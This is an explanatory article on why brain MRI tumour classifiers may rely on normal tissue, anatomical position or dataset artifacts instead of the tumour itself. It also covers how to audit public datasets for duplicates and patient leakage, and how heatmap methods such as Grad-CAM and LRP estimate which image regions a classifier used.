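# Brain MRI classifiers that rely on normal tissue instead of the tumour

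## What it means for a brain MRI classifier to rely on normal tissue

A brain MRI classifier is a computer model that assigns a magnetic resonance image to one of a fixed set of classes, usually glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. *Explainable CNN for brain tumor detection and classification* (Iftikhar, Anjum and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 accuracies from earlier work, and 15 of them are 94% or higher. But a correct classification does not show which part of the image the model relied on. Iftikhar and colleagues warn that a model may use irrelevant features "such as normal soft tissues, instead of tumor areas", and that this could lead it to class healthy tissue as tumour or miss real tumours. They present this as a possibility and do not count patients whom a classifier misdiagnosed for this reason.

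Normal tissue here means brain and surrounding soft tissue that the tumour has not invaded or visibly altered. Much of the tissue just outside a tumour's outline is not normal in this sense, and some normal tissue still provides good evidence about the tumour.

### What an MRI slice shows

MRI mostly images the protons in the body's water. Inside a strong magnet, those protons behave a little differently depending on the tissue around them, and this difference makes it possible to tell brain from tumour, according to the National MagLab's *magnetic resonance imaging*. Doctors often also inject a contrast agent containing gadolinium. NIBIB, the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, explains that the agent makes the protons realign with the magnetic field faster, which brightens the image. In many tumours the agent leaks out of the blood vessels, so the tumour shows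 up as a bright patch.

A slice is a two-dimensional image taken from a three-dimensional scan. The slices in *Enhanced Performance of Brain Tumor Classification via Tumor Region Augmentation and Partition* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2015) are 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel is 0.49 mm wide, so the image spans about 25 cm, enough for the whole head. A round tumour 3 cm across would fill roughly 1% of it. The rest is healthy brain, skull, scalp and empty background, and all of it goes into the classifier along with the tumour.

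Some models process the whole MRI volume at once. Dorfner, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI*, describe these three-dimensional networks as the more common choice for brain MRI, but note that they need more computing power and are harder to train on small datasets. Two-dimensional networks can also start from models already trained on large image collections.

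### The three tumours and where they grow

Gliomas start in the glial cells, which support the brain's nerve cells. They make up about 3 in 10 brain tumours, according to the American Cancer Society's *Types of Brain and Spinal Cord Tumors in Adults*. They grow within the brain tissue and can appear almost anywhere in it. They range from slow-growing grade 1 tumours to glioblastoma, the fastest-growing kind, which accounts for more than half of all gliomas. On a scan, a glioblastoma typically has a bright, irregular rim around a dead core, with swelling in the surrounding brain (Alam, Messer and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic imaging and emerging image-guided neurointervention in brain tumors*).

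Meningiomas start in the meninges, the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. They are not strictly brain tumours, but the American Cancer Society says they make up about 1 in 3 primary brain and spinal cord tumours (those that start there rather than spreading there). A typical meningioma is a rounded mass that has a broad base on the dura, the tough outer layer of the meninges, and pushes inwards. It usually brightens strongly and evenly with contrast.

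Pituitary tumours start in the pituitary gland, a small hormone-producing organ at the base of the brain, and are almost always benign. The gland sits in the sella turcica, a saddle-shaped hollow in the base of the skull. *Neoplasms and tumor-like lesions of the sellar region* (Ugga, Franca and colleagues, 2023) describes how a larger pituitary tumour can widen this hollow, grow upward out of it and press on the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes cross.

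Each class therefore has a typical location, except glioma, which can occur in many places. A classifier can use these differences in location without measuring the tumour's texture or shape.

### How a CNN learns from labels alone

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. The network that Iftikhar and colleagues built is a fairly plain example. It takes a slice resized to 224 by 224 pixels and passes eight filters over it, each 3 by 3 pixels. It then halves the width and height of the resulting maps and repeats the process with 16 filters, then 32, and so on up to 256. Filters in the early layers pick up edges and textures. Those in later layers combine the earlier responses over much larger areas of the head. The last layers turn everything into four scores, one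 per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $z_k$ is the score for class $k$.

Nobody designs the filters by hand. Training adjusts their values, step by step, to bring the network's predictions closer to the labels that people have attached to the images. The size of the remaining error is the loss. *A robust approach for multi-type classification of brain tumor* (2024) gives the usual formula, known as cross-entropy, which Iftikhar and colleagues also use:

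$$C = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

There are $m$ training images, and $y_i$ is the label of image $x_i$. If the network gives a meningioma slice a 90% probability of being meningioma, that slice adds 0.105 to the sum. If it gives only 25%, which is equivalent to guessing among four classes, the slice adds 1.39. After each batch of images, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how each filter value affects the loss, and training adjusts each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

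The loss formula contains a label and a probability, but no term for where the tumour is or which pixels the probability came from. Suppose two settings of the filters both give the correct label a probability of 90% on every training slice, one by responding to the tumour and the other by responding to the outline of the head. Their losses are identical, so if the outline is easier to learn, training may well settle on it.

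Segmentation models, which outline the tumour instead of naming its type, are trained using outlines supplied by experts. A common loss for this task, the Dice loss, measures how much the predicted region overlaps the expert's, so marking the wrong part of the brain increases the loss. An ordinary classifier's training does not use expert outlines, even when they exist for the same images, so it does not directly penalise the classifier for relying on normal tissue.

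Iftikhar and colleagues attribute much of the problem to complexity, writing that large networks are hard to interpret and that this causes models to rely on normal tissue. This seems to confuse two problems. A network being hard to interpret explains why a fault can go unnoticed, but not why it arises. Training a small network with the same loss on the same images does no more to prevent it from using the wrong evidence.

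### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but not in general. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which groups a range of failures under it. In a toy example, the researchers trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its performance dropped to random guessing. It had learned the positions and ignored the shapes, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature.

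Developers usually test a classifier by splitting one collection of images at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This does not reveal whether the classifier relies on normal tissue, because any shortcut in the training part is also in the test part and raises the score on both. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such a test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. Only testing on data that differ systematically from the training data can do that.

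They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had become very good at identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the classifier could make a reasonable guess from the hospital alone.

Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic and tapped out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to tiny, unintended movements by its questioners, and that it failed when they did not know the answer.

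In a scoping review of medical imaging, Celi (2024) defines the effect as reliance on spurious correlations in place of clinically relevant features. Clinically relevant features need not be inside the tumour, and this distinction matters a good deal for brain scans.

### Signals outside the tumour mask

A tumour mask is an outline, usually drawn by an expert, that marks which pixels belong to the tumour. The pixels outside it can carry three kinds of information about the class: effects of the tumour on its surroundings, the tumour's anatomical position, and traces of how people collected or processed the images.

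Tumours change the tissue around them by causing swelling and pushing other structures out of place. *Dural masses* (Lyndon, Lansley and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for meningiomas. More than half cause swelling in the nearby brain, up to 72% show a "dural tail" (a strip of thickened, bright dura that leads away from the mass), and in 20% the neighbouring skull bone has thickened. An outline drawn tightly around the mass would leave out all of these signs, but a radiologist would use them. They are evidence of a meningioma but not proof, since nearly half of the cancers that spread to the dura from elsewhere in the body also have a dural tail.

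Gliomas pose a further problem for the mask, because the tumour extends beyond the bright region. *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* (2026), a review of surgery that goes beyond the visible margin, reports that tissue studies have found tumour cells even in regions that look normal on MRI. Some normal-looking pixels therefore show tissue that the tumour has invaded, which is not normal tissue under the definition above. A classifier may or may not be able to pick up anything from these regions, but we can't assume that all the tissue outside the mask is healthy.

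A tumour's **anatomical position** is evidence of its type. A mass in the sella is more likely to be a pituitary tumour than a similar mass elsewhere. Position helps most when appearance doesn't distinguish the types. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Retrieval of Brain Tumors by Adaptive Spatial Pooling and Fisher Vector Representation*, show a pituitary tumour that looks much like a meningioma, and observe that tumours of the same type often occur in similar places.

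The 2015 study by Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured how much the tissue around a tumour helps a classifier. They first gave the classifier only the pixels inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour, then widened the region by a margin on all sides. They repeated this with three ways of summarising the pixels, all simpler than a CNN: counts of grey levels, of which grey levels occur next to each other, and of typical small patches.

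| Pixel summary | Tumour only | 8-pixel margin (about 4 mm) | 32-pixel margin (about 16 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 71.39% | 82.31% | 78.68% |
| Neighbouring grey levels | 78.18% | 84.75% | 82.41% |
| Small patches | 83.54% | 88.19% | 87.26% |

Each patient's slices were all in either the training data or the test data, so the gain cannot come from recognising the patient. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to what typically lies next to each type of tumour: skull, grey matter and cerebrospinal fluid for meningiomas, white matter for gliomas, and the sphenoidal sinus, carotid arteries and optic chiasm for pituitary tumours. That is plausible, but a 4 mm rim also includes swelling and the contrast at the tumour's edge, and the experiment does not separate their effects from that of position. The classes also did not benefit equally. Using grey levels, the classifier correctly identified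 75.8% of pituitary slices, up from 53.5%, but mistook 63 meningioma slices for gliomas, up from 36.

A CNN could use position in much the same way. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the star-and-moon shortcut, because its filters respond to a shape wherever it appears. But a head has anatomical landmarks, so a late-layer filter that covers a wide area can respond to a bright mass just above the sphenoidal sinus, a combination that occurs in only one place.

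A tumour's position can also mislead a classifier. Ugga and colleagues list five conditions that account for almost 80% of lesions in the region of the sella, including meningiomas and astrocytomas (a type of glioma), so all three tumour classes occur there. A classifier that labelled every mass in the sella "pituitary tumour" would be right most of the time, but it would misclassify patients with meningiomas or gliomas there, for whom a second opinion is most useful.

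Some cues are **traces of collection or processing**, left by the people and machines that made the dataset. Skull-stripping, for example, is a routine step in which software removes everything but the brain from the image. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (2025) found that this step steered a CNN towards features such as brain volume. The paper describes these features as artificially introduced, though well established as signs of the disease. Wallis and Buvat, in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, attribute a bias in brain tumour data to the way radiologists picked the slices.

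Some features don't fit neatly under these headings. *An unexpected confounder* (Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika, 2024) lists age and sex, alongside scanner and site, among the known confounders in brain scans, meaning properties that can vary with the label without being the disease. Yet meningiomas are more common in women and in older adults, so a brain that looks old is weak evidence for meningioma. If a dataset's healthy volunteers are all students, a brain that looks young also becomes a very strong predictor of "no tumour" because of how the volunteers were recruited.

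The image region a classifier relies on does not show which of these signals it is using. A classifier that relies on the strip of skull beside a meningioma might be using bone that the tumour has thickened, the contact between the mass and the skull, or a difference in cropping between the hospital that supplied the meningiomas and the one that supplied the healthy scans. Only the first two would still be informative in a patient from somewhere else.

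## Checking the dataset for clues outside the tumour

If two hospitals crop their images differently, the difference is visible in the image files, so a developer can look for it before training a classifier. The first step is to find out where the images of each class came from, because that determines which differences to look for.

### The public datasets

Most published classifiers use the same few public collections. One is the Figshare set, which Cheng (2015) posted on the Figshare website as *brain tumor dataset*. It contains 3,064 contrast-enhanced slices of gliomas, meningiomas and pituitary tumours, but no healthy scans. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, count 233 patient identifiers in it. Each file includes a tumour mask.

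Three more collections come from Kaggle, a website where anyone can share data. The first, often called SARTAJ or Bhuvaji after one of its compilers, has 3,264 images in four classes. The second, Br35H, has 3,000 labelled images, half with a tumour and half without, without the tumour type specified. The third, compiled by Masoud Nickparvar, has 7,023 images in the same four classes as the first.

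According to *A Review of U-Net Based Deep Learning Frameworks*, the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS) has run every year since 2012 and supplies images from several institutions, with four types of MRI for each patient. The organisers remove the skull from the images, and expert radiologists outline the tumours by hand. The challenge concentrated on gliomas until 2023, when it added meningiomas, metastases and children's tumours. Its purpose is to outline tumours in patients who have one, so a developer who wants a "no tumour" class has to get healthy scans elsewhere. If those scans still show the skull, a classifier can separate the classes by the skull alone.

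### Tracing each class to its source

The Kaggle sets share images with Figshare and with each other. The "no tumour" images in the 7,023-image set come from Br35H, according to the description reproduced in Chaki's *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*. The compiler of the larger set suspected that the gliomas in the 3,264-image set were wrongly labelled, and replaced them with images from Figshare. The tumour images therefore come mainly from Figshare and the 3,264-image set, and the healthy ones mainly from Br35H.

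The class counts support most of this account. *LHW-Net* reports the counts for Br35H and the 7,023-image set below, and *Advanced deep learning-based brain tumor classification using a novel customized CNN* reports those for the 3,264-image set.

| Class | Figshare | 3,264-image set | Br35H | 7,023-image set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 1,426 | 926 | – | 1,621 |
| Meningioma | 708 | 937 | – | 1,645 |
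| Pituitary tumour | 930 | 901 | – | 1,757 |
| Tumour, type not given | – | – | 1,500 | – |
| No tumour | – | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The number of meningiomas in the merged set equals the sum of the counts in Figshare and the 3,264-image set. Br35H has only 1,500 images without a tumour, so it can't have supplied all 2,000 in the merged set. The other 500 probably came from the 3,264-image set, which has the same number of tumour-free images. The merged set also has 195 more gliomas than Figshare, and the description does not account for them.

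If a source supplies mostly one class, a classifier can score well by recognising the source, without detecting any tumours. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 "no tumour" images come from Br35H and none of the tumour images do. A classifier that recognised Br35H images by some trace of their processing, and called everything else a tumour, would be right on 75% of the "no tumour" images and 100% of the tumour images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, would be 87.5%.

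Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, tested how well file properties alone could separate tumour from "no tumour" images in the merged set. They trained a simple model (gradient-boosted decision trees) on each image's width and height, file size, colour mode and JPEG compression settings, but not on the image itself. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.959, where guessing would give 0.5. It did about as well as the study's fine-tuned ResNets, a common type of CNN.

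This does not prove that the ResNets used the source. A CNN receives only pixels resized to a fixed grid, so it has no access to the file size or compression settings. It could only use what those differences leave in the image, such as blur from enlarging a small image, overall brightness, or how tightly someone cropped the head. Vangala and colleagues call their result an upper bound on the non-anatomical signal, which seems too strong because pixels can also carry traces of a scanner that the file properties don't reflect. Still, the test takes minutes, and a high score means accuracy on this dataset is weak evidence that a classifier recognises tumours.

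Tracing the healthy images further back than Br35H gives no useful information about their origin. Nizamli (2026), in *Качество данных как фундамент* ("Data quality as a foundation"), audited Figshare, Br35H, the 3,264-image set and a small Kaggle collection by Chakrabarty for image provenance, label accuracy, duplicates, variety and patient privacy. Nizamli read the documentation, inspected images and ran reverse image searches on them. Only Figshare, whose images came directly from hospitals, met the basic standards. The descriptions of the other three refer to general sources such as "Google Images" and name no hospital or scanning protocol.

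The image searches also found wrong labels. All three Kaggle sets had diseased brains in their "no tumour" class, including some with confirmed tumours. Chakrabarty and Br35H both contained a CT scan of a liver tumour, labelled as a brain MRI with a tumour. The 3,264-image set included a tumour of the nose and sinuses labelled as a glioma. Nizamli warns that a classifier could learn the texture of CT images instead of the shape of tumours. This is plausible, but the audit gives examples without counting them, and Nizamli did not train a classifier to measure the effect. A few stray CT scans among thousands of images would matter much less than taking a whole class from a different source.

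### Comparing the images by class

Once the sources are known, a developer can check whether the classes differ in ways unrelated to tumours. This involves tabulating the width, height, border thickness and average brightness of the images in each class, along with the MRI sequence and viewing plane. A classifier could use any large difference as a shortcut.

The images in the 7,023-image set vary in size, and the dataset description advises users to remove the extra margins and resize. Resizing alone makes the dimensions equal but keeps the differences in framing. A head with a wide black border ends up smaller in the frame than one cropped to the scalp, and an image that was not square gets stretched. If one class has most of the wide borders, a classifier can still use head size to identify that class. Cropping every image to the head before resizing removes that clue, but not differences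 in sharpness or brightness.

The use of a contrast agent and the type of MRI sequence also need checking. The Figshare images all come from patients who had received a contrast agent, which also brightens blood vessels. If the healthy scans came from people who had not received one, a classifier could use bright vessels anywhere in the head as a sign of a tumour. Sequence type could provide a similar clue, because the fluid around the brain is dark in T1-weighted images and bright in T2-weighted ones. The 7,023-image set contains both types, so a developer should count them by class.

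The viewing plane is the direction of the cut. Axial slices are horizontal, coronal slices divide front from back, and sagittal slices divide left from right. Nizamli found that Br35H consists almost entirely of axial slices, whereas Figshare and the 3,264-image set include other planes. If this difference persists in the merged set, a sagittal slice is very likely to show a tumour because few healthy images are sagittal.

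For *BRISC*, Fateh, Rezvani and colleagues (2026) selected 6,000 images from the merged set and sorted them by plane. Of their 1,207 images without a tumour, 803 are coronal or sagittal. Even if those 803 included all 500 images from the 3,264-image set, the other 303 would have had to come from Br35H, which is unlikely if that collection is almost entirely axial. Either the plane labels or the accounts of the sources must be wrong somewhere, so checking the images is safer than relying on either paper.

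Software can identify the plane of an image when the dataset doesn't record it. Kim, Haehn and Rampersad (2025), in *MRI Plane Orientation Detection Using a Context-Aware 2.5D Model*, trained a network on more than one source, and it identified the plane correctly for 99.5% of BRISC test images. A version trained only on healthy volunteers from a collection called IXI was 99% accurate on other IXI images but 58% accurate on BRISC. Some of that drop may come from the tumours, since the IXI volunteers had none, but it shows how badly a network can do on a new collection even when the task is as simple as telling a side view from a top view.

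### Finding duplicates and near-duplicates

If copies of an image are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can label the test copy correctly by memorising any part of the image, including the healthy tissue.

Exact copies are easy to find with a cryptographic hash, which turns each file into a short code that is the same for identical files. Vangala and colleagues found that 22.3% of the test images in the 3,264-image set were byte-for-byte copies of training images. Nizamli reports that about a third of that set's "no tumour" images are exact duplicates. An exact hash can't detect altered copies like those in Br35H, where about two-thirds of the images are versions of others that have been flipped, slightly rescaled or changed in brightness.

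The usual tool for altered copies is a perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to images that look alike. It works poorly on brain scans, because most heads look alike when shrunk to a few dozen numbers. When Vangala and colleagues tried a common version on a collection of chest X-rays that contained no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images. They switched to comparing pixels. Each image is reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and the similarity of two images $x$ and $x'$ is their correlation:

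$$\rho(x,x')=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(x'_i-\bar{x}')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-\bar{x}')^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average brightness of the image. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread means that a copy with different brightness or contrast still scores close to 1. The threshold has to be high. The typical test image in the merged set had a correlation of 0.919 with its closest match in training, but the figure for the duplicate-free chest X-rays was 0.900. Vangala and colleagues set the threshold at 0.98, which flagged 460 test images, or 28.8%. Raising it to 0.995 still flagged 432, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cut-off. (Their copy of the set had 1,600 test images and 5,600 for training. That adds up to 7,200, so it was probably a later release than the one with 7,023.)

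The same comparison between collections showed that 82.9% of the 3,264-image set is also in the merged set. Anyone who trains on one and tests on the other is testing mostly on images from the same pool.

The evidence is mixed on whether duplicates explain the high scores. Vangala and colleagues trained nine types of network on the merged set and then removed the flagged images from the test. On average, balanced accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the test set the same and replaced more than a third of the training images with near-duplicates of test images, without changing the number of images or the mix of classes and planes. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, and the share of meningiomas that the network recognised rose by 7.5 points.

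Even with duplicates removed from the test set, a network may still recognise the patient or the source in the remaining images, so a stable score does not show that the benchmark is sound. Huang's result comes closer to measuring what near-duplicates contribute. But the team identified them with a perceptual hash, so some are probably similar slices from different people, which could have helped simply as relevant examples. Neither experiment supports the idea that duplicates account for most of the accuracy.

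### Splitting by patient

Removing duplicates leaves the neighbouring slices of each patient's scan. These are different images, so no duplicate check should remove them all, but they show the same head and tumour and were taken with the same scanner settings. The remedy is to put all of a patient's slices in either the training set or the test set.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested what happens when slices from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. They took scans from 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people, chose eight slices from each, and gave every person a random label. Because the labels were unrelated to the brains, a classifier should score about 50% on people it has not seen. Three CNNs scored between 49% and 53% when the researchers split the data by person, but between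 94% and 96% when they split it by slice.

The explanation is that they gave all eight slices from one person the same random label. If a developer picks a fifth of the slices at random for testing, the chance that a test slice has none of that person's other seven slices in the training set is about $0.2^7$, or 1 in 78,000. The network can therefore learn what each person's brain looks like, for instance the shape of the fluid-filled ventricles or the pattern of folds, and associate it with that person's label. The anatomy changes little from one slice to the next, so the test slice resembles one the network has memorised. When the data are split by person, the training set has no slices from the people in the test set, and the score falls to chance.

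With the true labels, the networks scored 94% to 99% on a slice-level split, almost the same as with random labels. When the data were split by person, the same networks scored only 66% to 69%. A classifier can therefore score highly on a slice-level split whether or not it has learned anything about the disease.

These were patients with Alzheimer's disease, whose signs are subtle on a single slice. Brain tumours are easier to see, so a classifier has less to gain from memorising the patient. Li and Oluwadare measured the gain on Figshare, where each patient has only one type of tumour and contributes 13 slices on average. They trained four CNNs under each kind of split, with the same number of images from each class in every test part.

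| Network | Balanced accuracy, split by patient | Balanced accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% |

ResNet50's error rate more than triples on new patients, even though the gap of 3 to 5 points is small compared with the 45 points in the random-label experiment. The slice-level split also made the networks' confidence look more reliable than it was. ResNet50's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.3 percentage points under the slice-level split and 3.2 under the patient-level split.

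It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from normal anatomy. Slices from the same patient share the tumour as well as the healthy brain, and remembering either would help a classifier. Li and Oluwadare tried to narrow this down by adding different slices to the training data while keeping the test images fixed. The added slices came either from the test patients or from different patients with the same tumour type. Those from the test patients tended to help more, but only one of the five main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even a clear result would not have separated the effect of the patient's normal anatomy from that of the tumour or the scanner.

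The Figshare dataset comes divided into five parts, or folds, with all slices from the same patient identifier in one fold. However, some patients might have more than one identifier. Li and Oluwadare found 42 identifiers that differ from another only in their final letters. Together, these cover 811 slices, over a quarter of the dataset. The dataset's author advised treating them as different people, but the original hospital records were not available to confirm this. A cautious developer can keep each group of similar identifiers in the same fold.

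The Kaggle sets have no patient identifiers, but Vangala and colleagues recovered some by matching images in the merged set to the Figshare originals. Of the test images they could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who also appeared in the training data. Anyone repeating this needs to transpose the Figshare images before matching, because Figshare stores them with rows and columns swapped. The method doesn't work for the Br35H images, which never had identifiers.

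Developers also have to split the data before augmentation, the routine step of adding rotated, flipped or brightened copies of images to enlarge the training data. Yagis and colleagues point out that augmenting first can put versions of the same image in both the training and test sets, and that this can happen with three-dimensional models too.

### What newer datasets change

BRISC is a cleaned version of the 7,023-image set. Fateh and colleagues kept only T1-weighted images, had a radiologist and a physician review the labels, and removed duplicates before splitting the data. They also added tumour masks, which several of the later checks depend on. They kept some brains with cysts and abscesses in the "no tumour" class, which makes it harder for a classifier to treat anything unusual as a tumour.

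Huang and colleagues removed another 50 byte-identical images that the cleaning had left in the published version, and they used a perceptual hash to link 1,174 training images to the test part. BRISC also inherits the merged set's main weakness. In the preprint of the same paper, Fateh, Rezvani and colleagues (2025) name Br35H as the source of the images without tumours, but the published files don't record which source each image came from, so users can't balance the sources across classes. Users also can't reliably split BRISC by patient. Fateh and colleagues separated likely matches by eye and acknowledge that this gives no guarantee. BRISC's data page, *BRISC 2025* (BRISC Dataset, 2026), describes the source material as "chest and abdominal scans", presumably by mistake.

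All 5,941 images in *BDNeuro-MRI (2026)*, including the healthy ones, come from what its description calls "Epic & CSCR Hospital" in Bangladesh. This removes the most obvious way to tell the classes apart by origin, but patients with suspected tumours may still have had a different kind of scan from everyone else, so the classes are still worth comparing. The compilers removed exact and near duplicates and confirmed that no image appears in more than one part of the split.

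The compilers call the result "leakage-free", but their checks don't establish this. The files carry no patient identifiers, and the compilers divided the images at random within each class. Their test treats two neighbouring slices of one patient's brain as different images, so one could be in the training set and the other in the test set. The best network in their comparison, a fine-tuned DenseNet121, scored 98.3%, but without the identifiers nobody can work out what it would score on new patients from the same hospital.

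## Making a heatmap of what the classifier used

Checking the dataset shows which clues outside the tumour are available, but not which ones a particular classifier uses. To investigate this, most researchers make a heatmap, a coloured overlay that estimates how much each region of an image contributed to the classifier's answer. The estimated contribution of a pixel or region is called its relevance. Each heatmap covers one image and one class, so the same slice can have quite different heatmaps for glioma and meningioma.

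Five methods are common in work on brain scans. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) trace the answer backwards through the network. Occlusion, LIME and the basic form of SHAP alter the image and run the classifier again. All five produce a heatmap whether or not it is accurate, so its accuracy has to be tested separately.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the network's feature maps, which are the grids of responses that its filters produce. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take these maps from the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to the most complex patterns and its maps still show where those patterns are.

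The software runs the slice through the network and records the feature maps and the score for the chosen class, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It then works backwards to find the gradient at every position in every map, meaning how much the class score would rise if the response there rose slightly. Averaging the gradients across a map gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

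Here $y$ is the score for the chosen class, $A_k(i,j)$ is the response of filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The software then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results together, and sets any negative values to zero:

$$L=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA_k\right)$$

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a very small network has two filters, each with a two-by-two map, and the chosen class is meningioma. One filter has a weight of 0.6, so its pattern counts towards meningioma, while the other's weight of −0.2 means its pattern counts against it.

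$$0.6\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix}-0.2\begin{bmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-0.4&0\\0&2.2\end{bmatrix}\ \rightarrow\ \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2.2\end{bmatrix}$$

The bottom right cell ends up with all the relevance. The last step changes negative values to zero, so the finished map doesn't show which tissue counted against the class. The top left cell lowered the meningioma score, but its −0.4 becomes zero, and it looks the same as the two cells where neither filter responded.

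Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they want to locate objects in photographs. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, the regions that lower the "cat" score probably belong to the dog, and keeping them made the maps worse at locating the cat. But removing negative values discards useful information when checking whether a classifier relies on normal tissue. Softmax depends on the differences between the scores, so a strip of skull that lowers the meningioma score favours glioma over meningioma just as much as one that raises the glioma score. The ordinary glioma map would show only the strip that raises the glioma score.

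A developer can recover the missing evidence in two ways. The first, described by Selvaraju and colleagues, is to reverse the sign of the gradients, which in the example gives the top left cell 0.4 and the others zero. The second is to map the glioma score minus the meningioma score instead of either score alone, which is possible because the method works on any output that has a gradient.

Averaging the gradients can also make the heatmap misleading. The weight of 0.6 might be the average of gradients of 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. If the zero belongs to the bottom right cell, a small change in that filter's response there would not affect the score, yet Grad-CAM still adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the cell for this filter. This can happen in networks such as VGG-16, an older CNN whose last layers treat each position separately, but not in a standard ResNet, which averages each feature map before its final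 layer and so has the same gradient at every position.

### What a Grad-CAM cell covers

Grad-CAM needs only one run of the classifier and part of a backward pass, but its maps are coarse. A ResNet reduces a slice of 224 by 224 pixels to final feature maps of 7 by 7, so each cell is 32 pixels wide, or about 3.6 cm on a Figshare slice that spans about 25 cm. A pituitary tumour 1 cm across would fill about 6% of a cell. The rest could hold the sphenoidal sinus, the carotid arteries and the optic chiasm, so if the map highlights that cell, a reader can't tell which of these the classifier used.

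The finished overlay looks more detailed than the underlying map. Software enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the slice and blends neighbouring cells into a smooth blob, whose curved edge comes from the blending and not from anatomy. Most software also rescales each map so that its highest value is bright red, so a map with a peak of 0.02 can look as strong as one with a peak of 2.2.

A different layer or network can give smaller cells. VGG-16 produces maps of 14 by 14 cells, each about 1.8 cm wide on the same slice. Earlier layers of a ResNet also give smaller cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers are much worse at distinguishing between classes.

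Another option is Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a fine one from guided backpropagation, a method that follows gradients back to individual pixels and keeps only the positive ones. The result looks much sharper, but *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis showing that guided backpropagation gives maps that do not depend on the network's later layers or on the labels. The fine detail may therefore be little more than the edges in the image.

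### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the class score among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its score, $f(x)$. They then pass this relevance back one layer at a time, keeping the total the same, until it reaches the pixels:

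$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

$R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the image. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed when the classifier processed the image:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $k$. If unit $k$ has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the rule gives them relevances of 3 and −1, which again add up to 2. If a unit feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each.

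A heatmap can include negative values as well as positive ones. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of microscope images, uses the common colour scheme of red for pixels that count towards the class and blue for pixels that count against it.

Keeping the total constant does not guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides the score according to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. In the example above, it would assign the inputs scores of 1.5 and 0.5. These also add to 2, but the input that lowered the score appears to support the class. Many rules satisfy the same constraint, so the user has to choose one.

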